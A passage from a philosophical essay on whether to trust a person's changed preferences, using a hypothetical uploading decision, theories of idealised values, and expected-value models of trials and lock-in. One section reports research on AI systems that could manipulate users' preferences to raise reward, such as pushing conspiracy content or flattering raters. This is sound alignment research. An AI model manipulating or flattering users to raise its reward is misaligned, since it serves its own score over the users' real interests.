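A rule that counts later satisfaction gives people a reason to become easier to satisfy. Suppose the clinic adds software that makes uploads ecstatic about being uploads. Life as an upload is otherwise the same, but Ruth's upload would now rate it at 102 instead of 12. If she judges each life by the values of the person living it, she should clearly upload. Under the weighted rule, uploading is worth 2w + 102(1 − w), which is more than 10 whenever w is below 0.92, even though the software gives her nothing she now wants.

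This is the manipulation problem, and it can arise even if Ruth knows all about the software and nobody deceives her. Pettigrew discusses a related case in which someone who hates oppression can either reduce it or change her own values so that she no longer minds it. If changing her values is easier and leaves her just as satisfied, she should do so under a rule based only on later satisfaction, but most of us would think less of her for it.

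Pettigrew's suggestion about similar selves helps here. Suppose Ruth divides 5 by the gap between the two selves' ratings of uploading, and gives her later self that much weight. Without the software the gap is 10, so the later self gets 0.5 and uploading is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7. With the software the gap is 100, so the later self gets 0.05 and uploading is still worth 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 102 = 7, which means the clinic gains nothing by making uploads more enthusiastic.

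But this treats discovery the same way as manipulation. If being an upload turned out to be so good that any sensible person would rate it at 102, Ruth would discount that rating as heavily as one produced by manipulation. The weight depends on how far apart the two ratings are, not on why they differ.

### How preferences change

To tell the two cases apart, Ruth needs to know both how and how much uploading would change her preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish decision-theoretic models of preference change that include the source of a change from those that only limit which changes are possible.

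One limit is that preferences should remain transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose Ruth prefers staying as she is to having a memory implant, and prefers the implant to uploading. If she comes to prefer uploading to staying, she must also change at least one of her preferences about the implant. A procedure that changed only her preference between uploading and staying would leave her preferring staying to the implant, the implant to uploading, and uploading to staying.

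The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a reason-based model, in which people's preferences depend on which features of their options motivate them. If a feature stops motivating someone, all the preferences that depended on it may change. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a philosopher who stops caring about intellectual work might reasonably come to prefer carpentry, but a switch to mathematical logic would be odd.

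Ruth could use this as a check. Suppose she opposes uploading because she values having a living body. If she stopped valuing that, she should also mind artificial hips and mechanical hearts less. If her upload loves being an upload but is still horrified by artificial hips, its view of uploading probably changed for some other reason.

Strohmaier and Messerli note that the reason-based model doesn't cover people who acquire a preference where they had none, which may be how many people would come to a view about uploading. The model also describes preference changes without providing a way to evaluate them. If Ruth stopped caring about having a living body, the model could represent the change in the same way whether she had thought it over or a technician had deleted the concern.

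### AI systems that influence their users

Engineers face a version of Ruth's problem when they train an AI system that can change what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she asks for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction may do better by calming her worries about her health than by nagging her to eat vegetables, in which case she ends up content but eating badly.

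Engineers often represent such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which affects how likely each possible next state is. A reward function gives each step a score, and the system tries to maximise the total. Carroll and colleagues add the user's "cognitive state" to this model, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change this cognitive state, and the reward function depends on it. The same action can therefore get different scores from the same user at different times, and the engineers have to decide which scores to add up.

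In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. With his current values, Bob would score the first showing at −100, but once he believed the theories, he would score each further showing at 100. If the system scores each showing by the values Bob holds at the time, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him.

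Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by every set of values the person could come to have. Bob's and Ruth's cases are both ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that engineers might give a system and find a fault in each.

| Objective | What counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's values at each step | Favours changing users so that they give higher scores later |
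| Final reward | The user's values at the end, applied to every step | Gives even more freedom to change users, because their earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The user's values at the start, applied to every step | Can lock in those values, or make the user miserable later |
| Natural shifts | The values the user would have had at each step without the system | Doesn't aim to improve the user's values beyond that course, and can still cause unwanted changes |
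| Constrained real-time reward | The user's values at each step, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | Often leaves the system with little it may do |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the user away from it |
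| ParetoUD | A course of action must be at least as good as inaction by every set of values | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Initial reward can hold users to values they no longer have. This fault is easy to miss because relying on a user's original values seems to remove any incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that served his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he had changed his mind.

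Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to systems that recommend videos or posts, because these often learn from clicks, which record what users want at that moment. They compare final reward to a common way of training chatbots, in which people read a model's answers and say which they prefer. An answer may already have flattered or misled these people by the time they judge it.

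Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues consider real-time reward in cases with two sets of values and a one-way change between them. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the long-run average score per step is higher after the change than it could be without it. Ruth reached the same result when she counted each year as a separate self, since enough years at 12 will outweigh one year at 2. But a system that looks only one step ahead may fill a user's screen with clickbait to get clicks today, because it doesn't count the later loss of her trust, as a system with a longer view would.

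An AI adviser that followed initial reward would keep Ruth biological, and one that followed final reward would get her uploaded. Like initial reward, ParetoUD would keep her biological, because uploading is worse than doing nothing by her present values. But ParetoUD gives the status quo a large advantage. If Ruth had always been an upload and a clinic offered her a body, the same objective would keep her an upload. It protects people from changes that some version of them would reject, even when that version is mistaken.

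Carroll and colleagues also show that the right objective may depend on facts missing from the model. If we keep the numbers in Bob's case but change the story, the influence can look welcome instead of sinister. The four numbers in Ruth's table could equally describe someone who rates joining a cult at 2 but would rate it at 12 as a member, or a child who would rather play outside than learn to read. We would advise these people differently, so our advice must depend on something other than the numbers.

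These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that engineers know how users' values will change and what would happen if the system did nothing, and in practice engineers would have to estimate both. Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

The problem gets worse when one decision changes many people's preferences. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, consider a planner whose decisions affect what the members of a group will want later. A familiar principle forbids choosing one option when every member prefers another. Kulkarni and Neth show that a planner who maximises long-run welfare will sometimes violate this principle, and they think it loses its force in such cases. If everyone in a town had Ruth's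 values, this planner might upload them against their unanimous wishes, expecting them to be grateful afterwards. That seems a good reason to keep the principle, or at least to require the planner to convince the townspeople first.

More recent work considers how people's preferences change as well as whether a system satisfies them. In a workshop paper, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that engineers should aim to govern how AI systems shape their users' values, so that those values develop coherently, without manipulation, and in ways that people endorse on reflection. Reflective endorsement wouldn't settle Ruth's choice, since she might endorse her present values on reflection and her upload might also endorse its own.

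Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. This could help Ruth interpret the 2 and the 12. If her upload still valued friendship and independence as she does, and had only stopped wanting a body as a means to them, her preferences would have changed much less than the gap between the two numbers suggests. If it no longer cared about its friends, its 12 would come from someone with very different values.

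## Present, later and idealised judgements: which should count

Ruth rates life as an upload at 2, and her upload would rate it at 12. A decision rule can combine these numbers, but combining them doesn't show whether either is mistaken. That depends on what makes a life good for the person who lives it. One view is that a life is good for Ruth if it fits her present values, in which case her upload's rating matters only where it corrects an error. Another is that a life is good for her if someone who has lived both ways would approve of it. On that view the correct rating is 12, and Ruth's present rating is only a guess. Some philosophers reject both views and think either that Ruth should be guided by what she would value if she fully understood her options, or that some lives are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them.

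### Present values

Blackford defends present values mainly by elimination. He considers three possible guides to a choice about radical enhancement: the values we have now, the values we expect to have afterwards, and values that bind us regardless of what we want. His example of the third comes from Ted Chu, who believes that humanity's purpose is to create vastly superior "cosmic beings" and that human happiness matters only as a means to such goals. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt this mission unless it serves something they already care about, and he finds no convincing answer.

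We can also ask why Ruth should act today on a liking for upload life that she doesn't have. She might answer that she wants her future self to be happy, whatever it turns out to like. That is a good answer, but it appeals to something she wants now. Any reason that persuades her to defer to her upload must do the same, so in this sense Blackford is right that she has only her present values to choose by.

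This doesn't commit Ruth to saying "never". Someone who buys her niece a record she herself hates is still acting on her own values, because one of them is that her niece should enjoy her birthday. Ruth could likewise give a great deal of weight to her future self's 12. Blackford's argument is therefore compatible with almost any choice of weights in Pettigrew's sum.

Blackford thinks that our present values include some openness to changing them. Children generally want to grow up, even if they sense that it will change what matters to them. An aspiring doctor may want to acquire the values that suit a doctor before she knows what they are. He doubts that many people want to keep their values exactly as they are. If Ruth doesn't, the fact that uploading would change her values is not in itself a reason for her to refuse.

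Openness to change needs limits. Blackford suggests that enhancement should not undermine the empathy and social bonds between people, which he assumes we all value. By this standard, Ruth could accept an upload that lost interest in food, but not one that lost interest in her brother. Beyond that, people have to work out which changes they would welcome. Openness is least helpful in the most radical choices, because the first people to upload will have no role models to help them decide.

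### Human values

Agar gives another defence of present judgements, based on what he calls species relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that one species is right to value may have no value for another. On this view, people should judge enhancements by human standards, not by how much they raise a capacity. A drug that multiplied memory by a thousand would be a bigger enhancement than one that doubled it, but it might be much worse for a human being to take. If Ruth's upload no longer counts as human, the upload may be right to rate its life at 12 while Ruth is right to rate that life at 2.

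Blackford replies that all human societies share only a few general values, such as the society's own survival, love of kin and some sympathy for strangers, and that these leave plenty of room to disagree about uploading. Shared values may even favour enhancement. Agar accepts that people want longer lives and greater abilities, but worries that radical enhancement would serve these wants at the expense of other wants. Blackford points out that our values needn't include staying human, and that it may be natural for human beings to resent their limits. The philosopher Niko Kolodny responded similarly to Samuel Scheffler's argument that we should embrace our mortality. He asked why we should be content with a merely human life, even if an endless life wouldn't be a human one.

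It is also unclear when an enhanced person would stop being human. Agar uses a common biological definition, on which the members of a species can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to breeding. Blackford thinks these barriers would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those between people of different cultures or classes. An upload couldn't breed with anyone, so by this definition it would fall outside the species at once. But whether Ruth could breed with other humans seems irrelevant to whether it would be good for her to follow a conversation again, especially since she is eighty and won't have children either way.

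Blackford suggests that Agar would do better to appeal to values he shares with his readers. Agar's case would then be an ordinary argument from present values, and it would give readers with different values no reason to accept it.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, considers the related worry that becoming posthuman would be no better for us than becoming a rhododendron would be for a clover, since each plant thrives in its own way. By "posthuman" he means a being whose health, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds anything a human can now reach without new technology. He replies in part that children already go through a change of this size. An adult has far greater powers than a baby, and nobody thinks that growing up is bad for the child. If people normally became posthuman, he says, we would regard anyone who failed to do so as unfortunate.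 He is probably right, but nearly everyone who thinks that growing up is good for children has grown up, so the comparison already relies on the judgement of people who have been through the change.

### Holding a later self to earlier ideals

Some people want their present values to govern their choices even after those values have changed. Derek Parfit imagined a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia, a socialist, who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will never consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man she married as having ceased to exist.

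The person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. But if the nobleman changes his mind, his wife may feel that nobody can release her, because she made the promise to the young man and a middle-aged landowner is now asking her to break it.

Many readers will want her to refuse. Suppose instead that the young man had been greedy, had made her promise never to let him give the land away, and had become generous at fifty. Few of us would want her to keep that promise. As with Burri's reversal of the pension case, we seem to side with the better ideals, whichever came first. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that earlier values should win because they are earlier.

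The older man may also have learned something. Suppose he discovers that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year. The young man wanted to help the peasants, so his wife would serve his ideals better by breaking her promise. Anyone who defends present values needs a way to distinguish a person who has lost his ideals from one who has learned what they require.

Ruth ticked "never" on a form, and an oath might have counted for more. Bostrom allows that a solemn vow, or a firm and well-considered desire, never to become posthuman could make it bad for a person to do so. Commitments to other people could have the same effect. He imagines a Mr Bloggs so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her strongest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom considers this a special case and expects that people could usually keep their commitments at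 least as well after becoming posthuman as before. That is plausible for a promise to finish a book, but less so for a promise to grow old with someone.

### The verdict of people who know both lives

The classic argument for trusting changed people is Mill's proposal that those who know two pleasures should judge between them, which Glover's symmetry test refines. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. If the pig or the fool disagrees, it is because they know only their own side of the question, and on this view young Ruth is in the fool's position.

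Bostrom applies Mill's argument to longer lives. He thinks a mentally sound 90-year-old is a better judge of whether her life is worth continuing for another year than she could have been at 20 or 40. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. Another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. The people answering on their behalf had expected them to give up much more.

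He makes a similar argument about abilities. Musically gifted people seem at least as eager as others to become more musical, which suggests that improvement is still worthwhile at the top of the human range. He thinks it would be strange if it stopped being worthwhile just beyond that range.

Bostrom acknowledges several weaknesses in his argument. If the fear of death is irrational, people close to death may be worse judges of the value of another year of life. Gifted musicians may be gifted because they always cared unusually strongly about music, and his claim that they are eager to improve rests on anecdote and his own observations. In any case, a great violinist can say whether her last improvement was worth the effort, and perhaps guess about the next, but she is no authority on having a thousand times her present ability. Agar's objection is to something closer to that larger change.

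In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gave a more general reason to distrust the judgements of satisfied people. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, because his taste has unknowingly adjusted to what he can get. If welfare were only a matter of getting what one wants, he would lose nothing by going without the grapes.

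Ruth's upload can't go back to its old body, so if it says that bodies are overrated, it may be like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from learning by asking what happens when the options change. If someone puts the grapes within reach, the fox will probably want them again, but a villager who has learned to enjoy city life won't stop enjoying it just because she is free to return. If the clinic offers the upload a new body and it then wants one, we should discount its earlier opinion of bodies. If its opinion stays the same, it may have learned something, but the procedure may instead have given it a fixed dislike of bodies, and Elster's comparison doesn't show which.

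Elster did not object to people who, like the Stoics, deliberately train themselves to want different things. If Ruth is tired of being hungry and chooses uploading partly to be rid of her appetite, she has planned her later indifference to food, whereas the fox did not plan to stop wanting the grapes.

Observers can have adaptive preferences too. Everyone so far has had to accept ageing and death, and this has probably affected what people say about longer lives. In a survey that Bostrom cites, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. Later, the same survey asked people to imagine that they could live to 100 or older if they kept to a careful diet, exercised regularly and avoided smoking, alcohol and stress, and 64 per cent said it would be worth it. Bostrom suggests that the first question may have prompted people to show that they had come to terms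 with death, though the second may also have made them picture a healthier old age. Ruth's "never" at thirty may have been adaptive too, since nobody could offer her the option then.

Mill's argument also requires someone who knows both lives from experience. No human being has been a pig, so his own example does not meet this requirement. Mill thought that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones, and he wanted judges who could still enjoy both. By this standard, an upload that can no longer enjoy a swim is not competent to compare swimming with whatever it does now. A vastly more intelligent upload might remember every conversation Ruth had and find them all tediously slow, but perhaps no longer know how much she enjoyed them.

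### Values that Ruth may already have

If neither Ruth nor her upload is a reliable judge, we could ask what Ruth would value under better conditions. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a theory of this kind in 1989. In Bostrom's summary, a thing counts as one of your values exactly when you "would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it" and were thinking as clearly as possible. Acquaintance here includes knowing what the thing is like as well as facts about it. The phrase "want to want" excludes cravings that people would rather not have, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette.

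In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom uses this theory to argue that people can explore posthuman life without giving up their present values. Some posthuman goods that we can't yet appreciate may already be among our values, because we would want to want them if we knew them properly. Agar illustrates this with a music lover who doesn't yet appreciate Bach's Mass in B minor. The Mass may already be among his musical values if he would enjoy it once he knew it properly.

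On Lewis's theory, what looks like a change of preference can be a discovery. At thirty, Ruth didn't want to be an upload, but after uploading she is delighted to be one. Perhaps life as an upload was a value for her all along, and she has only now become acquainted with it. If so, her earlier judgement was mistaken by her own standards, and she can defer to her upload's judgement without adopting anyone else's standards.

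Ruth's later judgement is a good guide only if acquaintance with life as an upload, and nothing else, changed her mind. Bostrom says that posthuman goods may be values for us because of our current dispositions, meaning what we are now disposed to want under the right conditions. Suppose that getting to know life as an upload, while keeping her present dispositions, would raise Ruth's rating of it from 2 to 7. The procedure also changes her dispositions, which raises the rating to 12. The first five points come from learning what that life is like, and the other five come from new values. If staying is worth 10 to her, she should stay, although she had badly underestimated life as an upload. If acquaintance alone would have raised her rating to 11, she should upload.

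She might also be wrong to rate her biological life at 10. If she fully understood what her failing memory would be like in five years, she might rate that life much lower. Nobody knows how to measure such figures precisely, but practical tests of insight may help us estimate them. One such test is whether the changed person can give reasons that the unchanged person accepts.

In Bostrom's 2008 version of the theory, something is valuable for a person if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it. Nobody alive meets these conditions, so Bostrom cautions that becoming posthuman might not be valuable even if everyone today approved of it.

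He nonetheless expects some posthuman lives to be very good, because so many more kinds of life would be possible. He compares us to a tribe that has lived only in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and suggests that such a large area probably contains something valuable. This gives the tribe a good reason to send scouts. But a larger area will probably contain more dangers too, and the tribe can expect to find good land somewhere without knowing which way to walk.

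In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea of idealised values to humanity as a whole by proposing a goal for a superintelligent AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where these wishes agreed. To decide whether to promote uploading, it would predict whether today's observers and future uploads would agree if they understood more, rather than just count the opinions either group holds. If they wouldn't agree, the proposal would give the AI little guidance.

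### Objections to idealised values

Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* objects that Bostrom treats an unknown as a reason. We might love a posthuman activity once we knew it, but we might equally hate it. Agar compares Bostrom to someone prepared to buy a house without seeing it. Bostrom could reply that he is only recommending a viewing, since he wants people to explore posthuman life carefully and gradually. But people can view a house without moving in, whereas they may have to become at least partly posthuman to find out what posthuman life is like.

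Agar also objects that the theory could remove values as well as add them. Posthumans with a much keener sense of smell might enjoy the scent of dog excrement. The worry is that this scent would then already be one of our values, and that we should alter our children so that they enjoy it too. Vaccari thinks this is a serious problem. Lewis's theory has that result only if *we* would want to want the scent once we were acquainted with it, and a posthuman's enjoyment may come from different dispositions. But the example shows how hard it is to separate becoming acquainted with something from acquiring new dispositions towards it. To know the scent as posthumans do, we might need their noses, and having those noses might make us enjoy it. A new brain could change both our experiences and our dispositions in this way on a larger scale.

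In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel questioned whether anyone could be fully acquainted with all the lives open to her. Descriptions are not enough, so she would have to experience the lives herself. But if she lived them one after another and remembered them all, she would miss something important about some of them. Sobel's example is an Amish life. Many Amish people know little about how others live, and this affects what their lives are like for them. Someone who remembered forty years as a banker couldn't experience an Amish life in that way. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But we have little idea how a mind would react to remembering so many lives at once, or why we should trust its preferences.

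Sobel's objection is less damaging when someone is comparing only two lives, as Ruth is. She has already lived as a biological person and would need to learn about only one alternative. But part of what her life was like at thirty depended on nobody being able to upload. A judge who knows what being an upload is like can remember that life but can't experience it again in quite the same way.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed judge would still need some particular character. A quiet, devout woman and a restless, ambitious one would notice and enjoy different things in the same convent. Any character will help the judge appreciate some lives and make her less receptive to others. If we altered her until she could appreciate them all equally, Ruth could reasonably ask why the preferences of such an unfamiliar person should matter to her. An idealised Ruth is a kind of changed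 person, so any doubts about whether the upload can speak for Ruth apply to the idealised Ruth too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces among countless tiny machines that compute something he has no concept for. As far as it can explain, the result isn't conscious, but it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. This mind may have seen something precious, or it may have gone badly wrong. If he should by definition value whatever it wants, then it can't have gone wrong, which is hard to believe.

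We could avoid this result by specifying more carefully which improvements to a person count as idealising her. Carlsmith considers three ways to do this and finds problems with all of them.

One way to idealise a person's judgements is to choose a procedure without consulting her own attitudes, for example by giving her all the facts. But she might end up with different values depending on the order in which she learned the facts. Suppose a novel would turn Ruth into an egoist if she read it before she had children, but would leave her unmoved if she read it afterwards. No further fact determines which order is right, so her idealised values would be indeterminate.

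The second option is to use whatever procedure she favours now. But she may not favour one, or she may favour one that protects her from learning anything upsetting. The third option is to use the procedure she would favour if she were idealised, but this is circular. Carlsmith compares it to a group that can't agree on how to vote and decides to use the best voting system. Many bad procedures would also pass this test, since people who have been successfully brainwashed may be grateful for it.

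Carlsmith also objects that relying on idealised values makes people too passive. Suppose Ruth has all the information and is thinking perfectly clearly. On the idealised view, she should do whatever she would choose under those conditions, but she is already in them and still has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to decide what to care about, because there is nothing left to find out. He would treat improved versions of himself as advisers, and would trust them less as they became harder to recognise or understand.

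These objections make it doubtful that Ruth has one exact set of idealised values. But they leave room for partial agreement among idealised versions of her, as Carlsmith accepts. Such agreement can rule out some options without settling the choice among the rest. For example, if hardly any plausible idealised version of Ruth would want to become a being that wants only bliss, she has a good reason not to become one, even if those versions disagree about ordinary uploading.

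### Value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes

Realists about value, in the sense used here, hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants or would want. On this view, uploading could be bad for Ruth even if she, her upload and every improved version of her approved of it. Realists therefore treat a judgement as at best evidence of what is good or bad, and think we should trust whoever is better at detecting value.

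Realists could disagree about who is the better judge of value. Bostrom suggests that philosophers may have failed to answer many traditional questions because human brains aren't good enough. If a better brain could also discover facts about value, an augmented Ruth might be a better judge than the original. But a realist who thought that living in a body was valuable in itself, and that people perceive this value partly through having a body, might expect uploads to stop perceiving it.

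To choose between these views, realists need a way to tell whether a change has made a person more sensitive to value, but they have no agreed list of correct answers to test her against. Realism therefore gives little help in recognising when the changed person is right, even though it allows her to be right in a sense that doesn't depend on her new preferences.

Blackford doubts that the idea of objectively binding values is coherent. Vaccari agrees with Agar that Bostrom needs such values, because he has to show that posthuman experiences are objectively better than human ones. Otherwise, Vaccari argues, Bostrom can't explain why people should seek one new way of life over another, such as having gills, wings or eyes that see every wavelength. But Bostrom may not need objective values if Lewis is right. One way of life could then be better than another because we would want to want it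 once we knew both, though it would be difficult to find out which ways of life meet that condition.

### Correction and corruption

When Ruth and her upload disagree, each position treats some causes of the disagreement as correction and others as corruption. The table covers four causes. The column for the changed person's verdict follows Mill in counting that verdict only if she can still appreciate both lives.

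| Why the later judgement differs | Present values | Changed person's verdict | Idealised values | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth had a fact wrong | Correction | Correction | Correction | Correction |
| She learned what the experience is like | Correction, if it shows her more of what she already cares about | Correction | Correction | Correction, if it helps her detect what is good |
| She talked herself out of wanting what she couldn't have | Corruption | Corruption, if she can no longer appreciate what she gave up | Corruption, if clearer thinking would undo it | Corruption, if the thing was good |
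| The procedure gave her new tastes | Corruption, unless she was open to such a change | Correction, if she can still appreciate her old tastes | Corruption, unless she would want those tastes if fully acquainted with them | Either, depending on whether the new tastes fit what is good |

Someone who faces a choice may also give more weight to pain, fear or practical details than she did from a distance. Defenders of idealised values would call this a correction if she would give them the same weight when thinking clearly, and a corruption if the change came from panic. Defenders of present values face a harder question, because both judgements were present ones when she made them. They must say whether the values that count are the ones she holds when she chooses or the ones she held when she was calm.

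Selection changes who is judging, so it neither corrects nor corrupts anyone's judgement. A million copies of one person should not count as a million of Mill's competent judges, because they all inherited their opinion from that person.

The four positions disagree most about new tastes. If Ruth's upload is glad because it can follow a conversation again, all four can treat its judgement as a correction, since she already wanted that before uploading and may have doubted that she would get it. If it is glad only because it has stopped caring about having a body, Mill's followers might still accept its verdict, provided it can remember and appreciate what it enjoyed about having one. A defender of present values would ask whether Ruth had been willing to stop caring, and a defender of idealised values would ask whether she would have been willing if she had understood both lives.

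## Using present values for long-run technological choices

Ruth can decide for herself whose judgement to trust, but a parliament deciding whether to allow upload clinics has a harder choice. Its members disagree about whose judgement counts, and its law will affect people who don't exist yet. Even if the members accept that their own opinion of uploading may be unreliable, they still have to choose, because a country with no law on upload clinics in effect permits them.

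The parliament has four broad policies to choose from. It could decide by present values and make the decision permanent, say by writing a ban into a constitution that nobody can amend. It could permit uploading and let each person decide. It could ban uploading for now and return to the question later. Or it could allow a small, reversible trial and decide based on the results.

### What a trial is worth

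Suppose a ban is worth 10 to the society. Adopting uploading is worth 30 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the parliament thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is good. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × (−20) = 0. If the parliament had to make a permanent choice today, it should choose the ban.

A trial reduces the value of the outcome by 2. The society adopts uploading if the participants approve and bans it otherwise. If they approve only when uploading is good, the trial has an expected value of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 16, which is better than the ban.

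But participants may also approve of uploading if it is bad. Let b be the chance that they do. This mistake would give the society −20 instead of 10, a loss of 30. Since there is a 60 per cent chance that uploading is bad, the risk of this mistake lowers the trial's expected value by 0.6 × 30 × b = 18b, from 16 to 16 − 18b. The trial is better than the ban only if b is below one third. If participants would approve whatever happened to them, b is 1 and the trial is worth −2, which is 2 less than adopting uploading without a trial.

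Participants can also reject a good option, which is a smaller loss. If they do this with probability c, the trial's value falls by another 0.4 × 20 × c = 8c. In the earlier augmentation example, 90 per cent of recipients would approve of the augmentation if it were good. Suppose the panel's verdict is as reliable as one recipient's. If 20 per cent would also approve of a bad augmentation, the trial is worth 16 − 3.6 − 0.8 = 11.6. If 80 per cent would, the trial is worth only 0.8, although it is much more likely to end in approval.

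Before acting on the participants' approval, the parliament should check how much it raises the chance that uploading is good. Adoption and a ban have the same expected value when that chance is 60 per cent, since 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10. If participants always approve of a good option and approve of a bad one with probability b, their approval raises the chance from 40 to over 60 per cent only when b is below about 0.44. When b is between one third and 0.44, their approval would be worth acting on but not worth giving up 2 to get.

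The case for trials therefore depends on how informative later endorsement is, and the parliament may do better to improve the test than to run it sooner. If b is 0.5, the trial is worth 7. For another 2, the parliament could have inspectors check that nobody had edited the uploads, and ask participants for reasons that unchanged people can accept. If this cut b to 0.1, the trial would be worth 12.2.

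Some volunteers may approve of life as an upload partly because they volunteered. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Hardly anyone has a settled preference about life as an upload.

These calculations also need a standard of what is good that doesn't come from the trial. If "good" meant "approved by the participants", b would be zero by definition, no matter how the clinic got their approval.

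### Comparing the four policies

Permitting an option amounts to testing it on everybody, without the cost of organising a trial. Suppose a good option always catches on, while a bad one spreads with probability s. Permission is then worth 18 − 18s, which is better than the trial if s is no more than about 0.11 above b. People may know their own lives well, which would make s small, but competition could push them into accepting a bad option.

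Delay keeps the 10 from the ban and adds the chance of a better decision later. Suppose that if uploading is good, later people discover this and lift the ban with probability k, and that adoption is then worth 25 instead of 30 because of the wait. Suppose also that if uploading is bad, they lift the ban anyway with probability m. Delay is then worth 10 + 6k − 18m.

| Policy | Value | How a bad option could get through |
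|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 10 | It can't |
| Permission | 18 − 18s | Choosers take it up anyway |
| Delay | 10 + 6k − 18m | Later people lift the ban anyway |
| Trial | 16 − 18b | Participants approve of it anyway |

On the day the parliament votes, a permanent ban and a temporary one have the same effect. But if k is 0.5 and m is zero, the temporary ban is worth 13 and the permanent one 10. The difference of 3 is option value, the extra value of keeping later choices open.

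Giving it up may still be rational. In this example, a permanent ban is better than delay whenever m is more than a third of k. Someone who expects later generations to be corrupted rather than enlightened has a reason to restrict what those generations can choose. But anyone with strong convictions can reason this way. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a democrat may think it reckless to leave open the possibility of fascism, and a fascist may think the same about democracy.

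### Reversible for whom

A trial of destructive uploading is reversible for society, which can still ban the procedure after ten people have gone through it, but not for those ten people. Brain implants could be irreversible for society even if surgeons could remove anyone's implant in an afternoon, because hospitals and courts might have come to rely on staff with implants.

Suppose that if participants reject uploading, the ban still fails with probability r, perhaps because a rival country has copied the technology. The probability that a bad option gets through is then b + (1 − b)r. If b and r are both 0.2, this probability is 0.36 and the trial is worth about 9.5, slightly less than the ban. If one of them were zero, the trial would be worth 12.4. Uploads that could copy themselves would be especially hard to recall, so a trial should forbid copying until the results are in.

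People who are about to die are the obvious volunteers for uploading, since they have the least to lose. But their approval may not apply to anyone else. If life as an upload is worth 4, a dying woman whose remaining life is worth 2 gains by uploading, and a healthy woman whose remaining life is worth 10 loses. The parliament would be wrong to open the clinics to everyone because the dying woman approves, even though she could be right to approve. It could allow uploading for people in her position and leave open whether to allow it for others.

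### Lock-in and path dependence

MacAskill's Forethought essay replies to the objection that all this planning makes no difference in the long run, because later generations will make their own laws whatever the parliament decides. The essay belongs to the series *Better Futures*, which, according to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, also argues that the best possible future is a narrow target that humanity may well miss.

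An outcome is path-dependent if it could easily have been different had history gone another way. MacAskill looks for path-dependent effects that also last about as long as civilisation does and predictably change how good the future will be.

Lock-in usually means that a decision or a set of values can no longer be revised. MacAskill prefers a broader definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people could not predict its long-run form before then and can predict it much better afterwards. It also covers cases where rulers could change their minds but never will.

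Values have always changed, but MacAskill thinks this is weak evidence that they always will, since a ball bouncing around a roulette wheel also keeps moving until it settles in one slot. Until now, rulers have died, could not fix the next generation's values, and had no institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. Radical options could remove all three limits. If Stalin had been able to upload himself, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A zealot who could edit his own mind could make his faith immune to evidence. He could also make himself want to obey his teacher and want to keep that desire, which would protect it from later change.

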